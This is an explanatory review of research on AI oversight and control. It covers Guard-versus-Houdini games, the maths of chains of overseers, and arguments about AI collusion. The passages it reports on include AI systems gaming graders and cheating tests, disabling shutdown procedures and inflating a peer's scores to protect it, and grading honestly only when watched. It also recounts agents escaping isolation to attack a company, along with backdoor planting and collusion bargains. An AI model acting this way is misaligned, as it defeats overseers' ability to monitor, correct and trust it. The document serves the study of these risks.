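They expected a model's skill at a game to depend on its general Elo in three stages. Below some level, the model can't play properly. Above that level, its rating in the game rises in a straight line as its general Elo increases. Finally the rating levels off, because play can't improve once it is perfect, as in noughts and crosses. The researchers tested this on a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings roughly followed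 the three stages.

The slope of the rising part is how many points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general Elo. Guards and Houdinis have separate slopes, and the difference between them matters a great deal.

### Four games

The researchers tested up to fourteen models in both roles.

In Mafia, five players are villagers (the Guards) and one is secretly the Mafia (the Houdini). The Mafia eliminates a player each night, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote somebody out. Models with higher general Elo played both roles better, but skill as a villager rose faster with general Elo than skill as the Mafia.

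In Debate, both debaters are Houdinis, and the judge, who cannot see the source text, is the Guard. On three of the four sets of questions, better judges found the right answer more often, while better debaters were no more successful at fooling them. On the fourth set, neither side improved much.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini changes a working program so that it still passes its usual tests but gives a wrong output for one input. The Guard reads the program and labels it as tampered with or not. Even the strongest Houdinis rarely won more than half of their games against the weakest Guards. But Houdinis gained more from extra general ability than Guards did. They more often managed to write a change that worked, though they didn't get better at hiding it, so an overseer with a fixed skill at spotting tricks would still face more of them.

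Wargames is a role-playing game about a fictional company close to building very powerful AI. The company's AI (the Houdini) tries to win people's trust and escape, and a monitor (the Guard) tries to stop it. Another AI system narrates what happens over five imaginary months and decides who won. More capable Guards did better, but more capable Houdinis did little or no better. The narrator is a weak point, because an escape plan works if the narrator judges it plausible. Its stories were also repetitive. In 12% of the games, the scientist whom the AI tried to manipulate was called Dr Anya Sharma.

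The researchers conclude that a good oversight game should give Guards a head start, so that a Guard usually beats a Houdini of the same general ability. Guards should also improve faster than Houdinis as AI advances, so that their lead grows. In Backdoor Code, Guards have the head start, but Houdinis improve faster. If the fitted trends continue, a future model will be better at planting a back door than at finding one.

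### Multiplying the steps

A chain holds only if the Guard wins at every step, so the researchers multiply the chances:

chance that the chain holds = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

Suppose a developer wants a trusted system with a general Elo of 1,000 to oversee one with 1,400. In an even game, where a model's rating as Guard or Houdini equals its general Elo, the trusted system is 400 points behind as Guard and wins 9.1% of the time.

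The developer could instead use the trusted system to oversee a system at 1,200, and then use that system to oversee the one at 1,400. Each Guard is only 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. But both have to win, and the chance of that is 5.8%, lower than with a single step.

Now suppose the game gives every Guard a bonus of 400 points. The Guard at 1,000 then plays as well as the Houdini at 1,400, so it wins a single step 50% of the time. With two steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so both win 57.7% of the time.

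| Steps | Even game: each step | Even game: whole chain | Guard has 400-point bonus: each step | Guard has 400-point bonus: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 44.3% | 0.03% | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Splitting a step in two helps only if the Guard is more likely to win both halves than to win the single step. In the even game, it would have to win each half more than 30% of the time to beat the single step's chance of about 9%, but it wins only 24% of the time. Shrinking the steps further doesn't help, because a Guard that is always slightly behind never reaches even odds, and every step after the second cuts the chain's chance by nearly half. With the bonus, smaller steps let the Guard use its head start. Its chance at each step rises towards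 a limit of 91%, so adding steps beyond the second lowers the chain's overall chance.

When both slopes are 1, the researchers' formula for a chain of *n* equal steps is

chance that the chain holds = (1 + 10^((*d* − *g* + *g*/*n*) / 400))^(−*n*)

Here *g* is the difference in general Elo between the first Guard and the final target, and *d* is how far the target is ahead of that Guard in the game. They prove that one step is best both when *d* equals *g*, as in the even game, and when the game strongly favours the Houdini. If the game overwhelmingly favours the Guard, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of general Elo, so a chain across 1,500 points would work best with about nine steps.

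In such games a chain can greatly raise the chance that oversight succeeds. Suppose the target is 2,000 points ahead in general Elo but only 500 points ahead in the game. The formula gives a 5% chance of success with one step and over 99% with ten. But a chain can only build on an advantage that overseers already have. This weakens the hope that a long enough chain will always reach down to an overseer that people can control by themselves.

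The researchers also made every step the same size. If Guards improve faster than Houdinis, the early steps are the hardest, and a developer would do better to start with small steps and increase their size later. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues more broadly that empirical results like these lack a principled theory of how to allocate oversight.

### The chances in the four games

The researchers then used the lines they had fitted to each game to find the best number of steps. For a target 400 points above the first Guard in general Elo, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall as the target gets stronger, and beyond a difference of about 1,000 points they are close to zero in every game except Debate.

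Debate's success rate of 51.7% looks much better than the others mostly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the strength of the target. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a limited range of targets, and beyond that range one step is best, because the stronger Houdinis have overtaken the Guards.

All four rates are extrapolations. The models' general Elo ran from 1,103 for a small Llama model to 1,377 for a version of ChatGPT-4o, a range of 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. The researchers extended their straight lines beyond the data and assumed that neither side's rating would level off, although their own theory includes levelling off. The real chances are better than these if Houdinis level off first, and worse if Guards do.

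The formula is more useful for showing what a safe chain would need. Suppose a developer wants a chain across a 400-point gap to fail at most once in 10,000 attempts, and both slopes are 1. A Guard would have to be 2,000 points ahead of a Houdini of the same general ability with one step, and about 1,920 points ahead with two. At this standard, adding a step makes little difference, and nearly all the safety has to come from a game that heavily favours the overseer.

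### Does general ability predict skill at oversight?

The calculations assume that a single number, general Elo, determines how well a model plays. The researchers acknowledge that Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like. Results from newer models also suggest that skill at one game is a poor guide to skill at another.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had leading models play each other at chess, poker and Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess, with a rating of 1,325 to GPT-5.2's 933. But GPT-5.2 won the most at poker, where Gemini 3 Pro lost money overall, so no single scale of ability could rank the two correctly for both games. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, combine ten equally weighted games into one rating, but also publish separate skill profiles because the games draw on different abilities.

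An overseer's place on a general ranking is therefore weak evidence of whether it can catch the next system's tricks, and a developer would have to measure that ability directly at each step. These measurements could also help the developer find a system that is unusually good at spotting deception, which would give it an advantage as a Guard.

The trend may also be worse than the Mafia results suggest. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested 18 models in a game where some players secretly work against the rest. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Developers now train most leading models this way. If deception improves faster than detection, the slopes favour the Houdini, and a chain that works for today's models could fail a few steps later.

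The same experiments also suggest a way to help the overseer. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple probes on the internal numbers of models they had told to pretend to be dishonest. Given one deceptive statement and one honest one, the probes scored the deceptive one higher over 95% of the time, even in situations very different from their training. *Among Us* is only a game, and a model might learn to hide the patterns that the probes rely on. But a Guard that can examine its opponent's internal numbers has an advantage that no player in the four oversight games had.

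### What winning a game proves

In nested oversight, each overseen system becomes the next overseer, so people need to know that it is trustworthy. None of the four games shows this. A Guard that wins at Backdoor Code has caught the stronger system tampering with a program, which is a good reason not to make that system an overseer. Developers would first have to retrain it and find out whether the retraining had worked. The researchers measured single steps of detection and assumed that a win at one step provides a trustworthy Guard for the next.

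Detecting deception may not be enough to prevent the harm it causes. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had AI systems negotiate the sale of a used car. The seller knew that the car's transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, but was told not to say so. A small AI monitor read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when the seller was hiding something. Warned buyers walked away more often, but the less capable ones often couldn't use the warning to make a fair offer and still accepted bad deals. Sellers that knew about the monitor behaved differently, though some still concealed the fault.

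A weak overseer could be in the same position as those buyers. It might correctly suspect a stronger system but then accept a clever explanation or propose a repair that does not work. This is a reason to give overseers simple responses, such as blocking an action or calling a person, that do not require them to outthink the stronger system.

The Houdinis in the four games also had no aims of their own, because the researchers told them to deceive. The researchers would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially, but many of the models' owners do not allow such training. Planning an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out, so the Wargames rate might be too pessimistic about today's systems.

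Multiplying the chances also simplifies by treating the steps as independent. The researchers say that dependencies between steps could make errors worse or better. If the same weakness decides every game, failures tend to happen together, which can help. In the two-step chain with a 76% chance at each step, the chain would hold 76% of the time instead of 57.7% if both Guards always won or lost together.

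But shared weaknesses also affect the measurements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that developers who wrongly treat research results as independent will be overconfident about safety. Suppose a developer tests ten steps in the same way, finds a 99% chance of success at each, and calculates that the chain will hold about 90% of the time. If the test has a blind spot and the true figure for every step is 90%, the chain will hold only about 35% of the time. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that if a correction doesn't work, the failure may persist through later systems, which would then share it.

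### Repeated attempts and several overseers

The rates above are for building one chain once. The researchers point out that if developers keep building new chains, and any failure means a permanent loss of control, the chance of remaining in control shrinks with every attempt. They measure this with a control half-life, the time after which the chance has dropped to one half:

half-life = (time between attempts) × log(1/2) / log(1 − chance of failure)

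If a developer builds a new chain every year and each has a 10% chance of failing, the half-life is about six and a half years. With a 1% chance of failure, it is 69 years. Building chains less often also lengthens the half-life, so the pace of development matters as well as technical work.

The researchers hope that more realistic games will eventually let them estimate the chance that powerful AI escapes human control. They call this chance the Compton constant, after a story that the physicist Arthur Compton calculated the risk that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. For now, such estimates come from expert judgement. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Tegmark, who puts the probability of losing control "way above 50%" if companies race to build superintelligent robots without restraint. Christiano (2026),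 in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. These figures cover much more than the failure of a chain of overseers, so they are not evidence for or against the model.

An overseen system can also try more than once within a single step. According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), independent attempts add exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing power. A player that makes ten attempts and keeps the best beats an equal player's single attempt ten times out of eleven, the same odds as a 400-point lead gives. Ten private attempts could therefore help a Houdini as much as the whole gap in the worked example, provided it can tell which attempt is best before the Guard sees it. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis did something similar by thinking of five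 back doors and choosing the most promising.

Attempts that the Guard does see are much riskier for the Houdini. Suppose each back door has a 10% chance of getting past the Guard. If developers only delete the ones they catch, a system that tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. If they shut the system down the first time they catch it, the chance is only 10%, because its first attempt has to succeed. What people do after an alarm can matter more than a few hundred points of overseer skill, but the four games don't measure this effect.

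Developers can also use several overseers at once. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines the objections of several weaker overseers into one penalty on a stronger agent's actions and adjusts the penalty's strictness based on how often violations occur. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate was 9.7% in a test where the agent was instructed to plant security flaws in software, and 10.9% in a set of text-based games. These results are encouraging for weak overseers, but the method's guarantee assumes that people learn after every step whether the agent did harm, which they wouldn't if the agent hid the harm well.

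Adding overseers helps only to the extent that they miss different things. Five Guards that each catch 60% of back doors would together catch 99% if their mistakes were independent, but only 60% if they all missed the same ones. Guards from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore argues that people must measure independence instead of inferring it from the vendor's name. It proposes giving pairs of systems the same test problems and counting how often both fail on the same one. Such a test reveals shared blind spots, but not whether the Guards would choose to help the Houdini. The researchers also set aside that possibility when they assumed that debaters would sincerely oppose each other.

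## Would AI systems set against each other cooperate instead?

The calculations for chains of overseers assume that every Guard tries to win. But a Guard might deliberately let the Houdini through under a deal that benefits both. That would be collusion, in which AI systems cooperate against the people who set them to check each other. Karnofsky counted collusion among the main ways that AI checks and balances could fail.

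An overseer can also fail without colluding with the system it checks. It may copy misconduct it has seen in other systems, or it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks, which are called correlated errors. People might not be able to tell from the result whether collusion, copying or correlated errors were the cause, but these call for different remedies. Rewarding informers could break up a conspiracy, but it wouldn't help when two systems overlook the same flaw.

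### Why rivals might make a deal

In 2022 Yudkowsky considered a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences, each with its own aims. He expected the twenty to cooperate and leave people out, even if they didn't like each other or want similar things. Each would get something if they seized control together and divided what they gained, but might get nothing if they kept exposing each other's plots and people stayed in charge.

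He did not think people could join the bargain, because each party has to predict whether the others will keep their word, and people can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence. If they could, he added, they would not need to set AI systems against each other, because they could bargain with a single system or build one that they knew would cooperate.

In one of his examples, an AI system designs microscopic machines for people but secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second system, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the designs. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through, without needing to know what the checker wants. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by warning people. In a simpler version, the designer hides a new superintelligence in its plans,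 built to divide everything between the two systems. The checker can see it, but people can't.

The first version requires a checker that can verify a promise by examining how another system thinks. Yudkowsky says this rules out systems of about human ability, so the example does not predict how today's models would behave.

Copies of one system would find it easiest to coordinate without talking. Suppose a developer isolates two copies and asks each whether the other has cheated. They run the same program on the same question, so apart from random variation they will give the same answer. A copy that understands this can treat its own choice as settling what both will do, and it may prefer that both stay silent. Different systems might also coordinate this way if better reasoners converge on the same methods. That is more speculative, because two systems that reason equally well can still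 know different things and disagree about their chances.

Another argument for expecting collusion draws on history. Rival colonial powers often settled their differences at the expense of the people whose land they wanted. The powers dealt with each other constantly and understood each other's terms, while a local ruler who tried to play them off against each other met each side only occasionally. AI systems that exchange thousands of messages for every one that a person reads would have a similar advantage. But the powers could talk whenever they liked, whereas the designer of an oversight scheme has some control over which AI systems can communicate.

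### Conditions that make collusion hard

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that whether AI systems collude depends on how people arrange them. He made this argument in a 2019 report, defended it in a 2022 exchange with Yudkowsky, and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
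|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one system refuses to join | The plot can still work | The plot fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| Communication | Any two systems can exchange information freely | Information passes only through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and hard for the others to observe |
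| Knowledge | Every system knows that the conditions above hold, and knows that the others know | Systems lack shared knowledge of the facts that matter for strategy |

Suppose a country wants a plan for protecting its power grid. Under Drexler's approach, several different AI systems would propose plans and several others would look for flaws, so that any one critic could expose a trick. Each system would see only the information it needed. The developers would use fixed models that carry no memory from one question to the next, so no system could return another's earlier help. Drexler says engineers have reason to do most of this anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics give better answers.

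Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, against the view that none can, so an example of systems that would collude doesn't refute him. But a developer also needs to know whether its own arrangement would prevent collusion, and Drexler lists conditions to check without saying how far each one has to go.

Yudkowsky accepted that some possible set of superintelligences would not cooperate against people. He doubted that anyone could find such a set with current training methods, which produce enormous arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret. He could believe that relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate, but asked how they could protect the world from stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler replied that weaker systems could still help people build strong defences in advance, which is a different task from overseeing the stronger systems.

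Yudkowsky also objected that looking for deception in other systems would teach an AI system to think about minds, rivals and deceit, which are skills it would also need for a plot. He thought a single system confined to one engineering subject, with an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds at all, would be safer, though still not safe. Narrow classifiers avoid much of this problem, but it is a real drawback of the more capable overseers that debate and recursive oversight require.

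Adding more systems makes a plot harder to keep secret, but how much harder depends on how independently they decide. Suppose each system in a plot has a 10% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, a plot by two stays secret 81% of the time and a plot by twenty only 12% of the time. If all twenty reason alike and make the same choice, their plot stays secret 90% of the time. One reader of the exchange pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel can more easily gather enough support for a coup in a larger one. But a coup needs only part of the circle, so the example shows why Drexler wants systems in which a plot fails unless everybody joins.

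Debate does badly on most of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion. Its two players are usually copies of the same system, and they read everything the other writes over many turns. Another reader, who found Drexler's argument convincing, thought that preventing collusion would take careful design and large groups. This reader expected the chance of collusion in an unrestricted two-player game, such as debate, to approach certainty as the systems approached superintelligence. Two features of debate make collusion harder, since either player can break an agreement to collude by itself and the reward is zero-sum.

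### What each side would gain

Some participants in the 2022 exchange argued about whether rivalry would be enough to stop two AI systems from cooperating. Suppose the two could overpower people together and then flip a coin for control of the universe, but people would switch both off if they didn't cooperate.

Suppose first that each system cares only about its own victory, which is worth 1, and that every other outcome is worth 0. Then

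value of cooperating = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

value of both being switched off = 0

Each system prefers to cooperate, although each wants the whole universe for itself.

Now suppose the game is truly zero-sum, so that one system's victory is exactly as bad for the other as it is good for the winner. A victory is worth 1, the other's victory is worth −1, and both being switched off is worth 0. Then

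value of cooperating = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

value of both being switched off = 0

The systems no longer gain by cooperating with each other, but they don't lose by it either. People would still have to give one of them a reason to side with humans.

Even fierce rivalry has little effect on the choice if it falls short of this. If each system values the other's victory at −0.9, cooperating is still worth 0.05, which is better than nothing.

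People can encourage a system to expose a plot by rewarding it for doing so. Suppose two systems plot together with a one-in-five chance of success. If they succeed, each has an equal chance of final victory, and if they fail, both are switched off. For a system that cares only about its own victory, joining is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of a certain victory, so it would rather inform if the reward is worth more than that. With twenty plotters, joining is worth only 0.01, so a smaller reward is enough. If a plot between two systems is certain to succeed, the reward would have to be worth half the universe.

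The reward also has to be something the system wants and believes it will receive. Developers who don't know a system's aims will struggle to choose a reward it wants, and a system that expects them to switch it off anyway has no reason to help. Much of the disagreement is about how likely the plot is to work. Yudkowsky has in mind systems so capable that people could hardly stop them, and Drexler wants to use capable systems while people still control their information and communication.

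One participant argued that two systems that want to remake the universe in different ways are natural enemies, so any alliance between them would be temporary, and either might just as well ally with people. Others replied that a later quarrel between the systems would not help people if the systems had already disposed of them. An alliance with people is also attractive to a system only while people have power to offer.

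Debate's zero-sum reward does not guarantee that the debaters will oppose each other. The reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, but a system can acquire other aims along the way. A system trained to win debates might come to value winning, or it might keep an aim from earlier training and debate well out of habit. Two boxers have opposite interests in a title, but both can gain by fixing the fight if a gambler pays them enough. Debaters might likewise gain things the score leaves out, such as more freedom or a longer life.

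Training a system against copies of itself makes this worse. The two sides have opposite scores, but if the system has an aim outside the debate, both copies share it. They then don't need a coin flip, because if either achieves the aim, both get what they want. In the example, cooperating would then be worth 1 to each.

Yudkowsky thought two systems with exactly opposite aims might have a reason to betray each other, but that creating them would require far more control over an AI's aims than anyone has. A participant answered that reversing the sign of a goal is easy. Reversing the sign of a reward is easy, but it doesn't reliably reverse what the trained system wants. An exact opposite could also be dangerous, because if the first system cared even slightly about people's welfare, the second would want them to suffer.

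Today's agents can work against each other when people give them conflicting tasks. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, a researcher on cooperation among AI systems, describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents sharing a codebase were told to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and some resorted to sabotage. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems side with each other by default.

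Competition over money produced a different result. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents compete in business, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels after training meant to make it resist hostile agents. Sellers compete for customers, but their game isn't zero-sum because they can all gain by keeping prices high. The cartels were collusion against the customers, and a small example of what the coin-flip calculation predicts. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model, which suggests that developers can influence it.

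### Mistakes in common

Two honest AI checkers can also miss the same faults. Suppose one checker misses 10% of the faults in a large program, and the developer adds a second that also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the faults, so 10 in every thousand get through instead of 100. If the second checker misses exactly the same faults as the first, all 100 still get through. If it misses 55% of the faults that the first one missed, 55 get through.

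Agreement alone is a poor measure of this, because two good checkers agree often just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In the intermediate case they agree 91% of the time. A standard measure of shared mistakes compares the two figures:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

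The intermediate case gives (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. Independent checkers score 0, and checkers that always make the same mistakes score 1.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take each model's confidence into account. They used it to study nine language models that judged, without seeing the correct answers, whether 39 models had answered thousands of hard questions correctly.

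AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, and a weaker relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for each model's actual accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a more capable Llama model's. Developers often avoid having a model grade its own work, but this result suggests that using a different model may not remove the bias.

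The judges had made no deal with the models they favoured. A judge that shares another model's mistaken belief will sincerely mark the mistake as correct, so the result is evidence of correlated errors. Promising a judge rewards for exposing flaws wouldn't help it see those errors.

The same researchers compared 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, pairing each model only with models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, improving each checker may not improve a pair of them. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults and have a similarity of 0.2, so 2.8% of faults get past both. If each then misses only 5% but their similarity rises to 0.6, 3.1% get past both.

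These measurements come from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues found a correlation without establishing its cause. Similar training data may be part of the reason, but they found that even a model with a different internal design might not be different enough. They also found that a strong model gained more from a weak supervisor when the two made different mistakes. This is a reason to avoid making each system in recursive oversight too similar to the last one.

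### Misconduct that spreads

Imitation differs from shared mistakes because one system's behaviour changes another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to measure imitation. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

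Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions and whether the tests had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The effect was strong in several models but not in all. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Misconduct therefore does not inevitably spread among AI agents. But the models may rank differently in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which a slightly older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

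Agents copied cheats partly because they took acceptance as permission. When the researcher added one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Even with no teammates, agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. But an accepted cheat also showed agents a method that worked, and many agents copied cheats that had not been approved.

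This second effect limits what an AI overseer can do by judging alone. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, nearly always one labeled as rejected. A developer could reduce this problem by removing rejected work from the record.

Honest agents reduced cheating if they spoke up early. In teams with one planted cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the cheat already had an "accepted" label, 82% cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label. Checks and warnings from other agents can therefore restrain misconduct, but an early mistake by an automated check can undo much of their effect.

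Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. After three further rounds on the first problem, the share of agents that cheated had risen from 11% to 30%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Throughout these experiments, agents imitated methods that helped them pass their own tests, without needing to bargain with or protect anyone. This imitation still weakens the assumption that many agents provide many independent checks, because a mistake in one place can change how agents behave elsewhere.

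A case study of about a hundred AI research agents at Google DeepMind suggests that some agents will resist when others cheat. According to tbreak, a technology website, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and agents used it to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, checking the false solutions, warning others and filing complaints. They could not stop the cheating because they had no tools for enforcing the rules. Drexler expects a few defectors to be enough, but that works only if somebody receives their complaints and can act on them.

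### Agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated against their developer's rules during a test that was not designed to study cooperation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and each was meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

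Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They mostly wanted to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the others. The coin-flip calculation assumes that each system cares only about its own victory, so it does not describe agents like these very well.

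The agents cooperated against rules that people had set, but none of them had the job of checking another, so this doesn't show an overseer making a deal with its target. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they worked to disguise their cheating from the automatic scorer.

Most of the agents involved ran on one internal OpenAI model, and they had similar reasons to cheat. Anderson argues that agents probably found each other because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some then cited their peers' behavior as a reason to continue, which looks more like imitation. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI believes that teaching agents to take direction from other agents made them more willing to defer to the group.

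The incident fits Drexler's conditions for collusion fairly well. The agents were similar, communicated constantly and acted over several days, and although there were many of them, the attack did not need them all. The incident fits less well with his expectation that ordinary engineering will favour conditions that disrupt collusion. OpenAI chose to isolate its agents, but the isolation failed. Developers also want agents that share files and work together for long periods, which removes several of Drexler's safeguards by design. His argument is much stronger for systems that answer one question at a time.

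According to Anderson, OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks, so the incident does not show how the agents would have behaved if monitored. He recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. He adds that having another AI grade the agents won't solve the problem by itself, because training that rewards bad behaviour the grader misses can teach agents to hide it better or to collude with the grader.

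### Overseers that protect the systems they judge

A few studies have tested whether a model will side with the system it is supposed to judge. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave eight leading models tasks at a fictional AI company. Each model had to grade another AI system or manage the files that contained it, and if it did the job faithfully, the other system would be shut down. The researchers never told the model to protect the other system. They only let it learn about its past interactions with that system.

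All eight models sometimes protected the other system by raising its scores, switching off the shutdown procedure or copying the system elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown procedure for a system it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually protected its peer openly, by refusing the task and calling the shutdown unethical. An open refusal does less damage to oversight than a false score, because people can overrule the refusal or find another judge.

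Some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and altered the scores when they thought nobody was. Developers who tested such an overseer in plain view would conclude that it was reliable. Secretly testing it on cases with known answers would be better, provided it could not tell these cases from real ones.

Potter and colleagues do not know why the models did this. They mention role-playing, patterns in the training text, and safety training that made the models' idea of harm too broad as possible explanations, and they don't rule out a real motive to preserve other systems. The models also protected systems that had been uncooperative, though less strongly, so returning a favour can't be the whole explanation.

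*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study with five of the models and found the same general effect, although some of the rates were very different. It then replaced the AI system being judged with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, people and AI systems received about the same protection. The models therefore seem to share a bias against causing serious consequences for whoever they are judging, rather than a special loyalty to other AI systems. The replication measured how often the behaviour occurred but did not establish its cause.

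The studies do not show collusion either. The system being judged made no offer and took no action, and the judge received nothing it could use in return. But a lenient judge fails when a bad verdict has serious consequences, which is when people most need an accurate one. An overseer with this bias might let a dangerous system keep running even if the two had never communicated.

Developers could apply Drexler's sixth condition by hiding from an overseer which system it is judging and what will follow from a low score. The models in these experiments learned about the other system and what would probably happen to it from company files and stored memories, so developers would also have to keep such material from the overseer. This would be harder if the overseer investigates another system's activity by reading company records, because the information it needs might also reveal the consequences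 of its verdict.

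## Does the argument apply to defence against someone else's AI?

In the schemes considered so far, the same people could retrain or switch off either AI system. When a criminal's AI attacks a hospital, the hospital controls at most the defending AI. Whether the inheritance argument applies depends on whether anybody controls the attacking AI.

### Hostile owners and escaped systems

If a criminal gang controls the AI it uses, then people can control a system that capable, at least well enough for the gang's purposes, and the hospital may be able to control one just as capable. The third premise of the inheritance argument, that people cannot control such a system by themselves, is therefore false in this case. The gang and the hospital are in an ordinary contest with similar tools.

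An AI system could be controllable enough for an attacker to use but too unreliable for a defender. A gang that wants to shut down a hospital's computers may not care if its AI also damages a dozen other networks, but the hospital needs an AI that can repair its software without leaking patients' records or switching off a ventilator.

Suppose an AI system has escaped its developers and nobody can stop it. Its developers presumably tried to control it and failed. If only an equally capable AI can defeat it, the defenders have to control that AI, probably in a hurry and with methods similar to the ones that failed. The inheritance argument then applies in full. It has less force if the escaped system is an old or small model, since developers may have stronger systems that they do control.

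The attack on Hugging Face falls between these cases, because OpenAI's agents broke the company's rules during a test it was running. A hostile state could also lose control of an AI it was using as a weapon, so defenders may not know which case they face.

### Good AI against bad AI

In a public exchange in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would disable anyone who might switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, answered that people would build in safeguards. If those failed, he said, a second machine designed only to neutralise the first "will win every time", given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared such machines to a police force with authority over AI systems but not people.

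Specialised machines often do beat general ones at the same task, as a chess program beats a chatbot at chess. But an attacker can choose a kind of attack that the defender wasn't built to stop. An AI that specialises in protecting a hospital's network is no help if the attacker bribes a member of staff. A general system can also write or run specialised programs of its own. LeCun also argued that people could destroy a superintelligent machine, since a virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. By the same reasoning, a weak attacker could badly hurt a strong defender.

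Specialisation is more useful for control, because a defender that can only look for flaws in software is easier to test than a general agent, for the same reasons that a narrow classifier is. LeCun's proposal is therefore most plausible where a narrow defender is enough, and weakest against an escaped system that can attack in many ways.

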